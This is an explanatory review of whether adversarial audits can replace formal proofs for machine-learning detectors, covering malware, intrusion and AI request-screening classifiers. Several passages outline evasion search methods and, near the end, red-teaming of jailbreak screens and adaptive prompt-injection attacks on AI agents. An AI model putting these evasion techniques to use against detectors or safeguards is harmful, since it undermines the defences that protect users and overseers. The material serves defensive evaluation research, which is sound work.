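# Can Adversarial Testing Replace Formal Verification for Machine-Learning Detectors?

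## What an adversarial audit claims and what a proof claims

A learned detector is a model trained on past examples to decide whether a file, network connection, account or message is malicious. Attackers alter what they send until it gets past the detector. There are two main ways to check in advance how well a detector will withstand this. An *adversarial audit* is an automated search for malicious inputs that the detector misses. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that, within stated limits, no such inputs exist. Audits usually require fewer resources and work on almost any model, which raises the question of whether a thorough audit can replace a proof.

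### Detectors, thresholds and threat models

Malware detection is one common use of machine-learning detectors. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared thirteen proof tools on a range of models, including three neural networks for malware classification, the largest with 1.5 million parameters. Intrusion detectors work on network traffic. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, trained four of them on 82 numbers describing each flow (an exchange between two machines), such as packet counts, packet sizes and timing. A newer use is screening requests that people send to an AI system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage screening system whose second stage is a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic language model.

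A detector turns an input $x$ into a score $s(x)$ and flags the input when the score reaches a threshold $t$. The *detection rate* is the share of malicious inputs that it flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. Zaro set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores of harmless flows, which gives a false-positive rate of about 1%. At that setting, each detector caught at least 99.9% of the attack flows from families it had trained on, but a 1% false-positive rate still produces ten thousand false alarms for every million harmless flows. The request-screening system refuses 0.05% of production traffic, or one request in 2,000.

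Those detection rates apply to attackers who make no effort to hide. An *evasion* is a malicious input that can still do its harm but that the detector does not flag. How easily an attacker can produce one depends on the *threat model*, the stated limits on what the attacker may change, what it knows and what resources it may use. In Zaro's threat model, the attacker controls what its own machine sends and when, but not how the victim's machine answers. The attacker can therefore change 42 of the 82 features, and a budget $\epsilon$ caps how far each can move. A budget of 0.2 lets the attacker roughly double a typical feature. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes white-box attackers, who have access to the model's internals, from black-box attackers, who can only submit inputs and see the predictions. The *detection rate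 under attack* is the share of malicious samples that the detector still flags after a given search for evasions.

### Two opposite claims

Take one malicious input, say a single attack flow, and let $S$ be the set of all the harmful versions of it that the threat model permits. An audit can establish that

$$\exists\, x \in S : \; s(x) < t,$$

which reads "there is a permitted version that the detector misses". A proof establishes that

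$$\forall\, x \in S : \; s(x) \ge t,$$

or "the detector flags every permitted version". Each statement is the exact denial of the other, so one of them is true and the other false. A single evasion settles the matter: it is a *counterexample*, a concrete input that violates the property, and it refutes the universal claim outright. A search that finds nothing settles nothing, because the evasion may lie among the inputs that the search never tried.

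If $S$ is finite and small enough for a program to try every member, the search is itself a proof. For detectors, $S$ is usually too large for that. Suppose that Zaro's attacker could only push each of the 42 features to one of its two limits. That alone would give $2^{42}$ combinations, more than four trillion for one flow, before any consistency rule removed some of them.

The two claims also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the model on it, though for an evasion someone must also confirm that the input still does harm. When two tools in Ladner and colleagues' competition disagreed about whether a property held, the organizers therefore put the burden of proof on the tool that reported a failure, since it could produce the input that violated the property. For results that a property holds, they name checkable certificates only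 as a longer-term goal. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives the theory behind this asymmetry. Deciding robustness for networks built from ReLU units (which output $\max\{0, x\}$) is co-NP-complete. In such problems every "no" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, but nobody knows of an equally short certificate for every "yes", and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists.

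To prove the universal claim, a verifier needs it written as a *specification*, a mathematical statement about inputs and outputs. Dreossi and colleagues treat the model as the system, the attacker as its environment, and robustness as the specification that the system must satisfy in that environment. Their framework also covers the attacker's search for an input that is admissible, is close enough to the original, and changes the model's behaviour in the intended way. An audit and a proof can therefore address the same $S$, and comparing them is fair only when they do.

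safeNLP, the text-screening benchmark in the 2026 competition, illustrates a specification in practice. Its developers reworded a sentence in ways that preserve its meaning, converted each rewording into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contains all the results. The specification requires the classifier to put every point in that box into the same class. Most of those points do not correspond to any sentence. The box lies in *feature space*, the numbers that a model takes as input, while sentences belong to *problem space*, the real files, programs, traffic or text from which software computes those numbers. A counterexample in feature space refutes the specification, but it is an evasion only if someone can build a real object that produces those numbers. Zaro checked this for network flows and found that between 74% and 93% of the altered flows, depending on the attack and budget,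 broke arithmetic identities that held in every clean test flow, such as bytes per second being total bytes divided by duration. Repeating the main attacks with those identities enforced changed the detection rates by only a few percentage points, but it still did not guarantee that a real sequence of packets could produce each flow.

### The lower-bound argument

In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), Goodfellow and Papernot observed that when testing finds $n$ inputs that make a system fail, it shows only that at least $n$ such inputs exist. A security guarantee needs a reason to believe that at most $n$ exist. They compared this to a familiar problem in ordinary software, quoting Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs."

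One of the four detectors in Zaro's results, a convolutional neural network, flagged 75.8% of attack flows at the large budget of 0.5 when the attack was computed on a substitute model. It flagged 22.0% when the same kind of attack was computed on the detector itself. An auditor who had stopped after the weaker attack could have said, correctly, that at least 24% of the flows have an evasion, but the true figure was at least 78%. Zaro describes the worst result over all the attacks tried as "not a certified bound", since a stronger attack could only lower it. Even an *adaptive attack*, one designed against the particular defence under test, gives only a lower bound on the share of flows that have an evasion.

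For the two detectors built from decision trees, Zaro could bound the failure rate from above and below by using an exact solver to check whether any evasion existed. For the random forest at a budget of 0.5, the solver proved that 98.8% of the sampled flows had no evasion within the limits and confirmed evasions for 0.7%. It left the other 0.5% undecided, so the failure rate on the sampled flows is between 0.7% and 1.2%. An attack alone, however strong, would have given only the lower bound.

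Goodfellow and Papernot acknowledge that statistical learning theory also provides upper bounds on error for ordinary test-set accuracy. But they add that these bounds are often too conservative for engineers to use, and typically apply to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. An attacker can choose inputs from outside that distribution.

In 2017, Goodfellow and Papernot wrote, "We should verify, but so far we only know how to test." The first verification system they cited had handled networks with fewer than a dozen hidden units. Verification tools have since improved. In the 2026 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, 1,982 of them by proof. Exact optimisation has also become much faster. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, cite speed-ups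 of three to six orders of magnitude since the early 2000s for one major class of solvers, and point out that a problem can be hard in the worst case and still tractable in practice. These advances do not affect the argument about bounds, which is a matter of logic. Goodfellow and Papernot also noted that the models of 2017 broke so easily that testing was enough to expose their flaws. They expected this to change as defences improved, and Zaro's tree-based detectors, whose performance barely fell under any attack tried, are the sort of case they had in mind.

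They also criticized the proofs of the time, which covered *local robustness*, meaning that the verdict stays the same for all permitted changes to one input. Nobody can list in advance every input around which a detector ought to be robust, so local proofs for a thousand known malware samples don't cover the next sample. A *global robustness* property holds for all possible inputs, including ones never seen. One example is that raising a certain feature never lowers the score, whatever the values of the other features. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) addresses this kind of guarantee for security detectors. Even a global property guarantees much less than "flags all malware", which nobody has defined mathematically.

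### How each method falls short

An audit can report "none found" either because there is nothing to find or because the search was too weak. Readers cannot tell which from the result alone, and the result looks like success. This is the main way an audit leads to *false assurance*, confidence in a detector that the evidence does not support.

Unlike an adversarial audit, a sound verifier fails by leaving a question undecided. A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every question put to it. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) explains that complete methods generally return a counterexample when a property fails, but scale poorly to large networks. Incomplete methods gain speed by approximation. They compute a range guaranteed to contain every output the model could produce,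 though the range is often wider than necessary. If the whole range stays above the threshold, the property holds. If part of it falls below, the model may be able to produce those low outputs, or they may come only from the approximation, so the tool returns "unknown". A complete method that runs out of time also leaves the property undecided.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool in the 2026 competition, combines both methods. It first searches for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property with approximate bounds, and returns "unknown" if neither works. In the main track, it found 1,007 counterexamples and completed 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN, the best tool, found 1,182 and completed 1,982. Some of that gap may come from the benchmarks, since SuperSimple took part in 17 and α,β-CROWN in 24. Still, plain search came much closer to the best tool's total (85%) than plain bounds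 did (27%).

An "unknown" may leave a good detector uncertified, and its operator may have nothing better than an audit to rely on. But the gap in the evidence is visible. Ladner and colleagues applied a similar judgement in their scoring, awarding 10 points for a correct answer and none for an "unknown", and deducting 150 for an incorrect result.

Some tools report that a property holds without proving it. SobolBox, another entrant, samples a network's outputs, refines the extremes by optimisation, and reports a property as holding if the extremes it has found do not violate it. Its developer accurately calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", since they are really "none found" results. Tools that rest on sound methods can also go wrong in practice. Eight of the thirteen entrants logged at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample, though this tally does not separate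 false proofs from failures claimed without valid evidence. One benchmark, SoundnessBench, tests for false proofs by planting counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find, so any proof claimed for an instance containing one must be wrong. Urban and Miné add that soundness often holds only for idealised arithmetic on real numbers, while computers round.

### Three senses of "substitute"

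If "substitute" means giving *the same guarantee*, an audit can substitute for a proof only when its search covers all of $S$. Otherwise, a clean audit shows only that the search found no evasion, however many attempts it made, whereas a proof shows that no evasion exists in $S$.

"Replace" may mean that an audit supports the same deployment decision as a proof. An operator can reasonably accept weaker evidence when a missed attack would do little damage, or when other defences back up the detector. In aviation, proofs have replaced some tests. Urban and Miné describe how DO-178C, a revision of the software standard for aircraft, opened certification to formal methods in the 2010s, so that proofs about individual functions can now partly replace unit tests. The certification process came to accept either tests or proofs for a particular purpose, although the two are not equivalent.

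The claim that adversarial testing can replace verification may also mean that an audit is *the best method available*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, in which testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past its request-screening system. They found no universal jailbreak, defined as one that can answer all eight target questions at half the level of detail an unprotected model gives. That is narrower than a finding of no evasion, and the same evaluation reports a small but non-zero rate of high-risk vulnerabilities. No proof of comparable scope is available. The proofs required by the safeNLP benchmark concern a text classifier with about 4,000 parameters, and they do not cover the language model that turns each sentence into numbers for that classifier.

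## How an automated search for evasions works

An adversarial audit starts with malicious samples that a detector already catches. A program alters each one, checks the detector's response and tries again, until the sample evades the detector or the budget runs out. The percentage of samples that succeed depends heavily on choices made during the audit.

### The search loop

The auditor begins by collecting unaltered malicious samples that the detector flags, since a sample it already misses needs no search. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) attacked seven published detectors of Android malware and tested only on malware that all seven caught. Detectors trained on apps from 2021 missed, on average, 63.8% of the unaltered malware from 2022, so the study's main evasion rates apply only to a minority of the malware in circulation. The attack's mean success rate also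 depended on how the researchers labeled apps. It rose from 78.8% to 94.1% when they counted an app as malware only if four antivirus engines flagged it, instead of two.

Next, the auditor defines $S(x)$, the set of permitted versions of a sample $x$. For real files, this is usually done with a list of changes that software can apply and rules about which ones conflict. McFadden and colleagues used 3,143 changes for the best known of their three feature sets, far too many to try in every combination.

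The search also needs an objective, a number that tells it whether it is making progress:

$$\min_{x' \in S(x)} f(x').$$

The simplest choice for $f$ is the detector's own score $s$. The program then searches for the permitted version with the lowest score, and any version that scores below the threshold $t$ is an evasion. At each step, the program proposes a change, queries the detector, and uses the result to choose the next change.

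An altered sample must still do its harm, so a low detector score is not enough. One way to check is to run the sample. In *Tarallo*, Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) attacked detectors that judge a program by the calls it makes to the operating system. They ran each original and each altered program five times in an isolated environment. An altered program passed if every call common to all the original's runs appeared in at least one of its own, and 89% passed. They regard this figure as a lower bound, because malware often behaves differently from one run to the next and some of the failures may be due to chance. But the check could also pass programs that no longer work, since it pools the altered program's runs and compares calls rather than damage. They also note that no general procedure can prove that two programs always behave identically, because of the halting problem,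 which no algorithm can solve.

The alternative is to restrict the catalogue to changes that should not break the program. McFadden and colleagues did this, and evaluated each change using its precomputed effect on the features. They therefore assumed that their evasions were still working malware. That assumption may not hold, as *DroidBreaker* (2026) reviews earlier attacks on Android detectors and concludes that keeping altered apps working is "far from being solved".

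Finally, the auditor records each success with its cost in queries and changes, and each failure with the budget spent on it.

### A worked example

Suppose that an auditor has 1,000 malicious samples and the detector flags 950 of them. A search with up to 500 queries per sample evades the detector on 120. The evasion rate is

$$\frac{120}{950} \approx 12.6\%,$$

and the detection rate under attack is

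$$\frac{950 - 120}{1000} = 83\%,$$

down from 95% without an attack. The two figures have different denominators. The evasion rate leaves out the 50 samples that the detector missed from the start, while the detection rate under attack counts them as misses. Subtracting 12.6% from 100% gives 87.4%, the share of the originally flagged samples that are still flagged, and a report that quotes this number without its denominator makes the detector look better than it is.

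The 83% is an upper limit on the worst case, meaning the detection rate against an attacker who finds every evasion that the threat model allows. To see why, let $Q_B(x)$ be the versions of $x$ that the search has tried after $B$ queries. Continuing the search adds versions to this set and removes none, so

$$\min_{x' \in S(x)} s(x') \;\le\; \min_{x' \in Q_{1000}(x)} s(x') \;\le\; \min_{x' \in Q_{500}(x)} s(x').$$

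A sample that has evaded the detector once stays on the list of evasions, so further searching can lower the detection rate under attack or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. For example, if another 500 queries per sample find 30 more samples that evade the detector, the rate falls from 83% to 80%.

This reasoning holds only if the longer search continues the shorter one. A fresh run that makes random choices may miss evasions that an earlier run found, so an auditor should pool the successes from every run. Similarly, permitting more kinds of change can only add evasions to $S(x)$, but it can make a particular search less successful because there is more to look through. In a side test by McFadden and colleagues, an older search method succeeded on 51.8% of samples with a catalogue of 662 changes and on 34.7% with the full catalogue, while their own method improved from 76.6% to 95.5%.

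The limit also depends on the 120 evasions being genuine. If 20 of the altered samples no longer do any harm, the audit has confirmed only 100 evasions, and the limit is 85%. The limit applies only to these 1,000 samples, and extending it to other malware requires a statistical argument.

### Families of search

Search methods differ mainly in how much access they have to the detector. With access to the model's internals, an auditor can compute the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each feature changes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every feature by the maximum allowed amount in a single step, in whichever direction increases the model's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings any feature that has exceeded the limit back within it. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment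 for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, ran both on models that sort network flows into twelve classes. With a limit of 0.1 standard deviations per feature, FGSM cut a neural network's accuracy from 99.1% to 49.5%, and forty steps of PGD cut it to 28.7%.

A gradient-based search doesn't work when a detector's output changes in jumps, as it does in a forest of decision trees. One workaround is to compute the alterations on a substitute model, though they may not also fool the original detector. Raj and colleagues did this with their random forest, using flows altered to fool the neural network.

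A score-only search uses the detector's score and needs no access to its internals. It changes a sample, keeps the change if the score falls, and otherwise tries another. The search can stall when no single change lowers the score, even if two together would. An evolutionary search reduces that risk by keeping a population of altered samples, combining and varying the most promising ones, and discarding the rest. This takes many queries to the detector, and two runs may produce different results.

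Many deployed detectors return only a verdict, so the search has no way to rank the versions they flag. It can try changes at random, or it can choose them based on a substitute model's scores and use the real detector only to check the result.

A learned policy is a model trained to choose the next change. Through reinforcement learning, it practises on many samples, receiving a reward when one evades the detector and a small penalty for each change or failed query. It applies what it learns to new samples, whereas the other methods start afresh each time. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2021) describes an early attack of this kind, by Anderson and colleagues, which got Windows malware past two types of tree-based detector.

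| Family | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | Model internals and a smooth output | Evasions in models that move in jumps; changes that no small step leads to |
| Score-only | A score for each query | Combinations whose parts do not help on their own |
| Evolutionary | Usually scores, and many queries | Evasions outside the lines that its population happens to follow |
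| Verdict-only | A yes or no for each query | Most rare evasions, unless a substitute model gives good guidance |
| Learned policy | Practice samples and a model to practise on | Evasions that rely on changes or features absent from its training |

Published results are hard to compare across these families because a new attack often brings both a new catalogue of changes and a new way of searching it. McFadden and colleagues separated the two by giving every attack the same access and, with one exception, the same catalogue. The older method that did better with 662 changes kept that smaller set. Each attack could query the target 20 times per sample and received only its verdicts. Any scores had to come from a substitute trained on different data. Substitutes and targets each covered seven detector designs, three feature sets and two training periods, which made 1,764 pairings.

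Across all the pairings, the learned policy evaded the target on 78.8% of samples, using 7.4 queries on average. Three earlier Android attacks succeeded on 56.6% to 65.2%. A control that picked changes at random reached 59.4%, about the same as the two earlier attacks that use changes in the score to choose their next step. Scores from a substitute evidently did not predict a different detector's behavior well, and most of the random control's success came from the catalogue itself.

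The policy gained its advantage through 25,000 practice runs against the substitute, which the 20-query budget doesn't count. The advantage also depends on how closely the substitute matches the target. The policy succeeded on 96.6% of samples when the two shared a design and a feature set, but on 73.0% when they differed in design, features and training period.

These averages hide large differences between detectors. The strongest earlier attack evaded DRMD, a detector itself trained by reinforcement learning, on only 25.2% of samples, even with a closely matched substitute. The learned policy evaded it on 90.2% with the same samples, catalogue and query budget.

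### Searching numbers and searching real files

Gradient methods work on the features, but an attacker has to send a real file or real traffic. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) attributes the difficulty to the mapping from files to features. This mapping usually has no inverse, so finding promising feature values does not give the attacker a file that produces them. It is usually not differentiable either, so a search cannot follow the gradient back to the file.

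*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) set out four constraints on a search that changes real objects, such as programs. The attacker must be able to carry out the change, the program must keep its malicious behaviour, the result must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive any cleaning that the defender applies before analysis. A feature-space search can change one number and leave the rest alone, but editing a program often also alters features that the attacker did not intend to change, which the paper calls *side-effect features*.

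Adding rules to a feature-space search only partly helps. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) used attacks that respect some of the known dependencies between features. It acknowledges that even these attacks cannot guarantee a matching piece of real malware. Zaro's consistency rules for network flows, described earlier, had the same limitation.

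Raj and colleagues' random forest had the best accuracy on unaltered traffic, 99.98%, but fell to 26.8% at a budget of just 0.01 standard deviations. Zaro's random forest was barely affected even at a much larger nominal budget. The studies used different data and measured different things. Zaro let the attacker change only the features it controls and counted the attack flows that the detector missed. Raj and colleagues altered all 30 features, including the flow's identifier and timestamp, and counted every wrong label among the twelve classes. A port scan labelled as a flood lowers their accuracy figure, although either label would raise an alarm. They also write that their attacks produce "broken network packet samples". Their figures measure how sensitive the models are to small shifts in their inputs, not how often attacks evade detection.

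Searching in problem space avoids impossible inputs. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) argues that such a search gives an accurate picture of the actual threat because it faces the same constraints as an attacker. However, the search can find only evasions that use the changes in its catalogue, and an attacker may know others. The changes available to McFadden and colleagues, for instance, could switch features on but never off. A problem-space search therefore tends to make the detector look better than it is, whereas a feature-space search tends to make it look worse because it may count evasions that nobody could build.

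Digregorio and colleagues measured how much an attack's success rate drops between a program's numerical representation and the real program. They first ran their gradient-based search on recorded sequences of calls, with full access to the detector. It evaded the detector on 97% to 99% of the sequences, depending on the dataset and on how much of each sequence it could alter. On one dataset it needed 27 changes on average, compared with 202 for an earlier method.

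The researchers then altered the programs themselves and ran them again. Because malware rarely behaves the same way twice, an alteration computed for one recorded run may not suit the next. They tried two remedies: computing the alteration for the longest recorded run, or for several runs at once. Between 57% and 99% of the new runs evaded the detector, depending on the remedy and the limits on alteration. The 99% result, under the tightest limits, was 72 of 73 runs, perhaps from as few as 15 programs at five runs each. In the largest test, 65% of 1,571 runs evaded the detector.

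The success rate fell as the limits loosened, even though a larger budget cannot reduce the number of evasions. Looser limits made more programs eligible and so increased the number of runs tested, which means the percentages describe different sets of programs. The study reports evasion separately from its 89% figure for preserved behaviour, so the share of altered programs that both evade the detector and still work may be lower than either figure.

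The researchers also tested a second detector that the search had not used, and between 47% and 63% of runs evaded it. This is weaker evidence about detectors in use, because the second detector missed the original malware at the recommended false-positive rate of 0.1%. The researchers therefore loosened its threshold until it flagged between 10% and 32.5% of harmless programs, far more than most operators could tolerate.

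### The practical case for an audit

Tarallo's results illustrate one of the main advantages of an audit, that it can test the system an organisation actually runs. The system recorded the behaviour of the altered programs and converted it into features before passing them to the classifier. The variation between runs, which greatly affected the outcome, arises before the classifier receives its input, so an analysis of the classifier alone would have missed it.

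An audit also does not need access to the model's internals. McFadden and colleagues applied one procedure to linear models, a random forest and several kinds of neural network, using only each model's verdicts. An organisation that buys a detector can therefore commission an audit without the vendor's cooperation, if it is allowed to submit samples and can build or obtain a reasonable substitute for the detector. A search with access to the internals is usually stronger, and a defender testing its own model has no reason to withhold them.

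A successful search produces an input that anyone can rerun and that defenders can use to improve the detector. In *adversarial training*, they add the evasions to the training data, retrain the model and attack it again. McFadden and colleagues did this for 15 rounds, with versions of the attacks that had full access to the model. The learned policy evaded detectors trained against it on 9.9% of samples on average, and the strongest earlier attack, which was not used in that training, evaded them on 16.3%. Training against the earlier attack worked much less well, leaving average success rates of 35.6% for that attack and 62.4% for the learned policy.

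After the random forest was trained against the earlier attack, that attack succeeded on only 7.8% of samples, but the learned policy succeeded on 77.4%. Training on evasions from one search had made the model resistant to that search and little else, so a defender needs to test a retrained detector with an attack that did not supply its training data. Training against the learned policy worked better, but the earlier attack still succeeded on 51.2% of samples against one neural network trained this way.

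The effectiveness of hardening also depended on how much of the catalogue the training covered. When the researchers trained the detectors against only half of the permitted changes, the learned policy succeeded on 8.7% of samples using that same half and on 91.3% using the full catalogue. Hardened detectors also performed worse on ordinary traffic. In the first month of testing, the average F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms into one measure, dropped from 80.4 to 74.8.

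The last advantage is that an operator can repeat an audit whenever the detector or the malware changes, and both change often. Without any retraining, the learned policy's success rate rose from 70.0% on malware from the detectors' training year to 95.4% on malware from three years later. Updating a detector can also make it easier to evade. McFadden and colleagues retrained hardened detectors each month on newly labelled apps. The detectors became better at catching new malware, but the success rate of an attack trained in advance rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding fresh evasions to each monthly update reduced it to 0.6%.

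The attack in this experiment stayed fixed for three years while the detectors changed, so the 0.6% shows only that the updated detectors still resisted an old attack. To estimate their detection rate under attack, an auditor would have to run a new search against each updated version.

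## When a failed attack says little, and whether AI agents search better

A new search helps only if it can find the evasions that exist. Researchers have documented many searches that could not, mostly in image recognition. In that field, a *defence* is a model, or an addition to one, meant to withstand *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly so that the model gives a wrong answer. The same mistakes can spoil an audit of a malware or traffic detector, because the same signals guide the search. Finding these mistakes has usually required a specialist to study the defence and write an attack for it. Researchers are now testing whether AI agents can do that work.

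### Why a search fails on a weak detector

A gradient-based search follows the slope of the detector's output, and some defences make the slope useless without making evasions any rarer. For example, if a detector rounds each feature to the nearest whole number before scoring it, a tiny change to a feature usually has no effect on the score. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, and the search stays where it started even if there is an evasion one unit away. Researchers call this *gradient masking* or *obfuscated gradients*. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, identify it as the most common reason why papers wrongly claim robustness. The usual fix is to replace the troublesome step with a smooth approximation during the attack and then check the results on the real model, but the replacement can also fail. In the *AutoAdvExBench* experiments, an AI agent wrote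 a substitute gradient that ran but only returned the sum of the image's pixels, which gave the search no useful direction.

Other defences transform each input at random, so the same input gets a different score on every query. Suppose that one version of a file has an average score 0.02 lower than another's, and that individual scores are normally distributed around each average with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Querying each version once picks out the better one only about 56% of the time. Querying each 200 times and comparing the averages picks it out about 98% of the time, but takes 400 queries. McFadden and colleagues allowed their attacks on Android detectors 20 queries per sample, too few for one such comparison.

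Some searches fail because they stop too early. If a search succeeds from one random starting point in twenty, a single run misses the evasion 95% of the time, and twenty runs all miss it 36% of the time. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much persistence helps attackers manipulate AI agents through the outside material those agents read. They set language models to attack other language models in 945 contests across 21 scenarios. The attackers succeeded 0% to 1% of the time in the first round, and 7.9% to 16.8% of the time over 15 rounds, in which they could see earlier responses and change course. Three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, but they also had three times as many contests, so some of that gain may come from the extra attempts rather than from differences between the models.

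A search can also pursue the wrong objective. Some systems pair a detector with a second model that looks for signs of tampering. An attack that lowers only the first model's score may produce inputs that the second model catches every time, and its developers may conclude that the pair is secure. The attacker needs an input that passes both models, so the search should minimise something like

$$f(x') = \max\{\, s_1(x') - t_1,\; s_2(x') - t_2 \,\},$$

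where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two scores and $t_1$ and $t_2$ the thresholds. This quantity is negative only when neither model flags the input.

An attack tuned to one defence may do little against another. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, studied this in models that control simulated robots while an attacker distorts their sensor readings. They ran one type of attack with 432 combinations of settings against six defences, and the strongest 5% of combinations for each defence overlapped little with those for the others. The type of attack also mattered. One defended walking robot earned a reward of about 5,781 without an attack. The strongest version of one attack reduced that only to 4,701, while the strongest version of another reduced it to 1,624. A tester who had tried only the first attack would have thought the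 defence fairly robust.

Andam and colleagues therefore ran 2,328 attackers against each model, where earlier studies typically used between 30 and 200. They also warn against averaging the results. In one comparison of five models, a model that failed catastrophically under a few of the attacks ranked first by both mean and median. Those few attacks are what matter in a security audit, since a real attacker would use them.

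Programming errors add to the problem. A comparison of 102 implementations of 20 published attacks found mistakes that kept some implementations from finding the best result and others from finishing.

### Defences that failed a second test

Closer testing has overturned many published results. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial images, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. The following year, they and Anish Athalye traced the apparent success of a series of defences to misleading gradients, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen recent defences, even though their developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that have been broken.

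That total is not a failure rate. Carlini and colleagues explain that researchers do not usually regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, and tend to publish when they find a weakness that many defences share. Breaks of single defences therefore often go unreported, and failed attempts probably do too.

In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a standard test that runs four attacks with no settings for developers to tune. Two are gradient-based searches with different objectives, which adjust their own step sizes. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the model's verdict, and the fourth uses only the model's scores and needs no gradient. The model passes on a given image only if all four attacks fail. A badly chosen step size can therefore no longer make a model look robust, and the fourth attack gives some protection against masked gradients.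 When researchers re-tested published defences with AutoAttack, nearly all were weaker than their developers had reported. A public leaderboard has since used it to evaluate more than 120 image classifiers.

The same uniformity limits AutoAttack. It makes only small changes to an image's pixels and takes no account of how a particular defence works, and developers can adjust a defence until it passes this one test. The leaderboard's maintainers therefore also invite results from adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack's output suggests that it has overestimated a model's robustness. Some designs need an attack written for them. In 2022, Croce and others re-examined nine defences that adapt the model or its input during prediction, and Carlini and colleagues list all nine among those overturned. Android apps and network flows would need a standard test of their own, because the changes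 permitted to them are quite different from small pixel changes.

The same thing happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

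A defence sometimes holds up under a second test. *AutoDojo* (2026) covers ten defences against instructions hidden in the material AI agents read. On one of the agents tested, an unchanging attack had almost never succeeded against five of the ten. An adaptive attack did better against four of those five, but the fifth, Progent, held up. Progent's result under the adaptive attack is stronger evidence than the original five results.

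Even the best such test can only, in the words of Nasr and colleagues, "fail to prove that the defense is broken". They also found that people searched better than programs. On a subset of their tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a red-teaming competition with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison was uneven because many people were competing against one program, but the gap is still a reason for caution about relying on the program alone. They note that in image recognition, simple programs break defences far more reliably than people can, and researchers had expected the same with language models.

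Evaluators can miscount even successful attacks. They often use another language model to decide whether an attack worked, and Nasr and colleagues warn that this model can also be fooled. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

### Testing whether an agent can do the specialist's part

Even when programs do the searching, someone has to work out why the standard attack fails on a particular defence and write one that succeeds. AutoAdvExBench tests whether an AI agent (a language model that can read files, run code and act on the results) can do this without help. All the defences in this benchmark protect image classifiers.

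To assemble them, Carlini and colleagues started with 612,495 papers posted on a preprint server over ten years. A simple text classifier narrowed these to about 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, narrowed those to 1,652 that might describe a defence. The researchers then selected by hand 211 that did describe one, came with code and differed enough from each other. They could not get most of that code to run after a few hours' work, usually because it depended on outdated libraries or lacked instructions. The 46 papers whose code did run yielded 51 implementations, since some papers propose several defences and others have been implemented more than once. The researchers added 24 implementations from a self-study course that Google published in 2020, which rewrites defences from the literature to be as simple and easy to analyse as possible.

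For each defence, the agent receives the code, a working version of the model, 1,000 images and a limit on how far each pixel may move. It can also receive the paper, though this did not help in early experiments. It must return 1,000 altered images that stay within the limit. A program then runs the defended model on them and counts the correct answers, so scoring requires no human judgement. If $a_0$ is the model's accuracy on the original images and $a_1$ its accuracy on the altered ones, the defence counts as broken when

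$$a_1 < \tfrac{1}{2}\, a_0.$$

This cut-off is coarse. One of the real implementations counts as unbroken even though its accuracy fell from 85.3% to 48.3% under attack, which more than tripled its errors. Carlini and colleagues prefer a plot of all the accuracies to a single count. Mechanical scoring is also easier for images than for malware, because someone has to check that altered malware still does harm.

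When the researchers gave three language models just the code and the paper, none wrote a working attack, even in eight attempts. They got further with an agent that divides the job into four steps. It first gets the target model to run on a given image, then obtains a usable gradient, then takes a single step along that gradient (FGSM), and finally extends this to many steps (PGD). In the benchmark's first version, from March 2025, the best agent on real code used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It completed the first step on 31 of the 51 real implementations, the second on 22, the third on 13 and the fourth on 11.

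The agent failed on 20 of the 51 defences before it had attacked anything, so those failures are no evidence about the defences. Old software caused many of the problems. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for version 1 of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version does not have. An auditor who saw only the final result, "no adversarial examples found", could have mistaken those 16 defences for the strongest of the 51.

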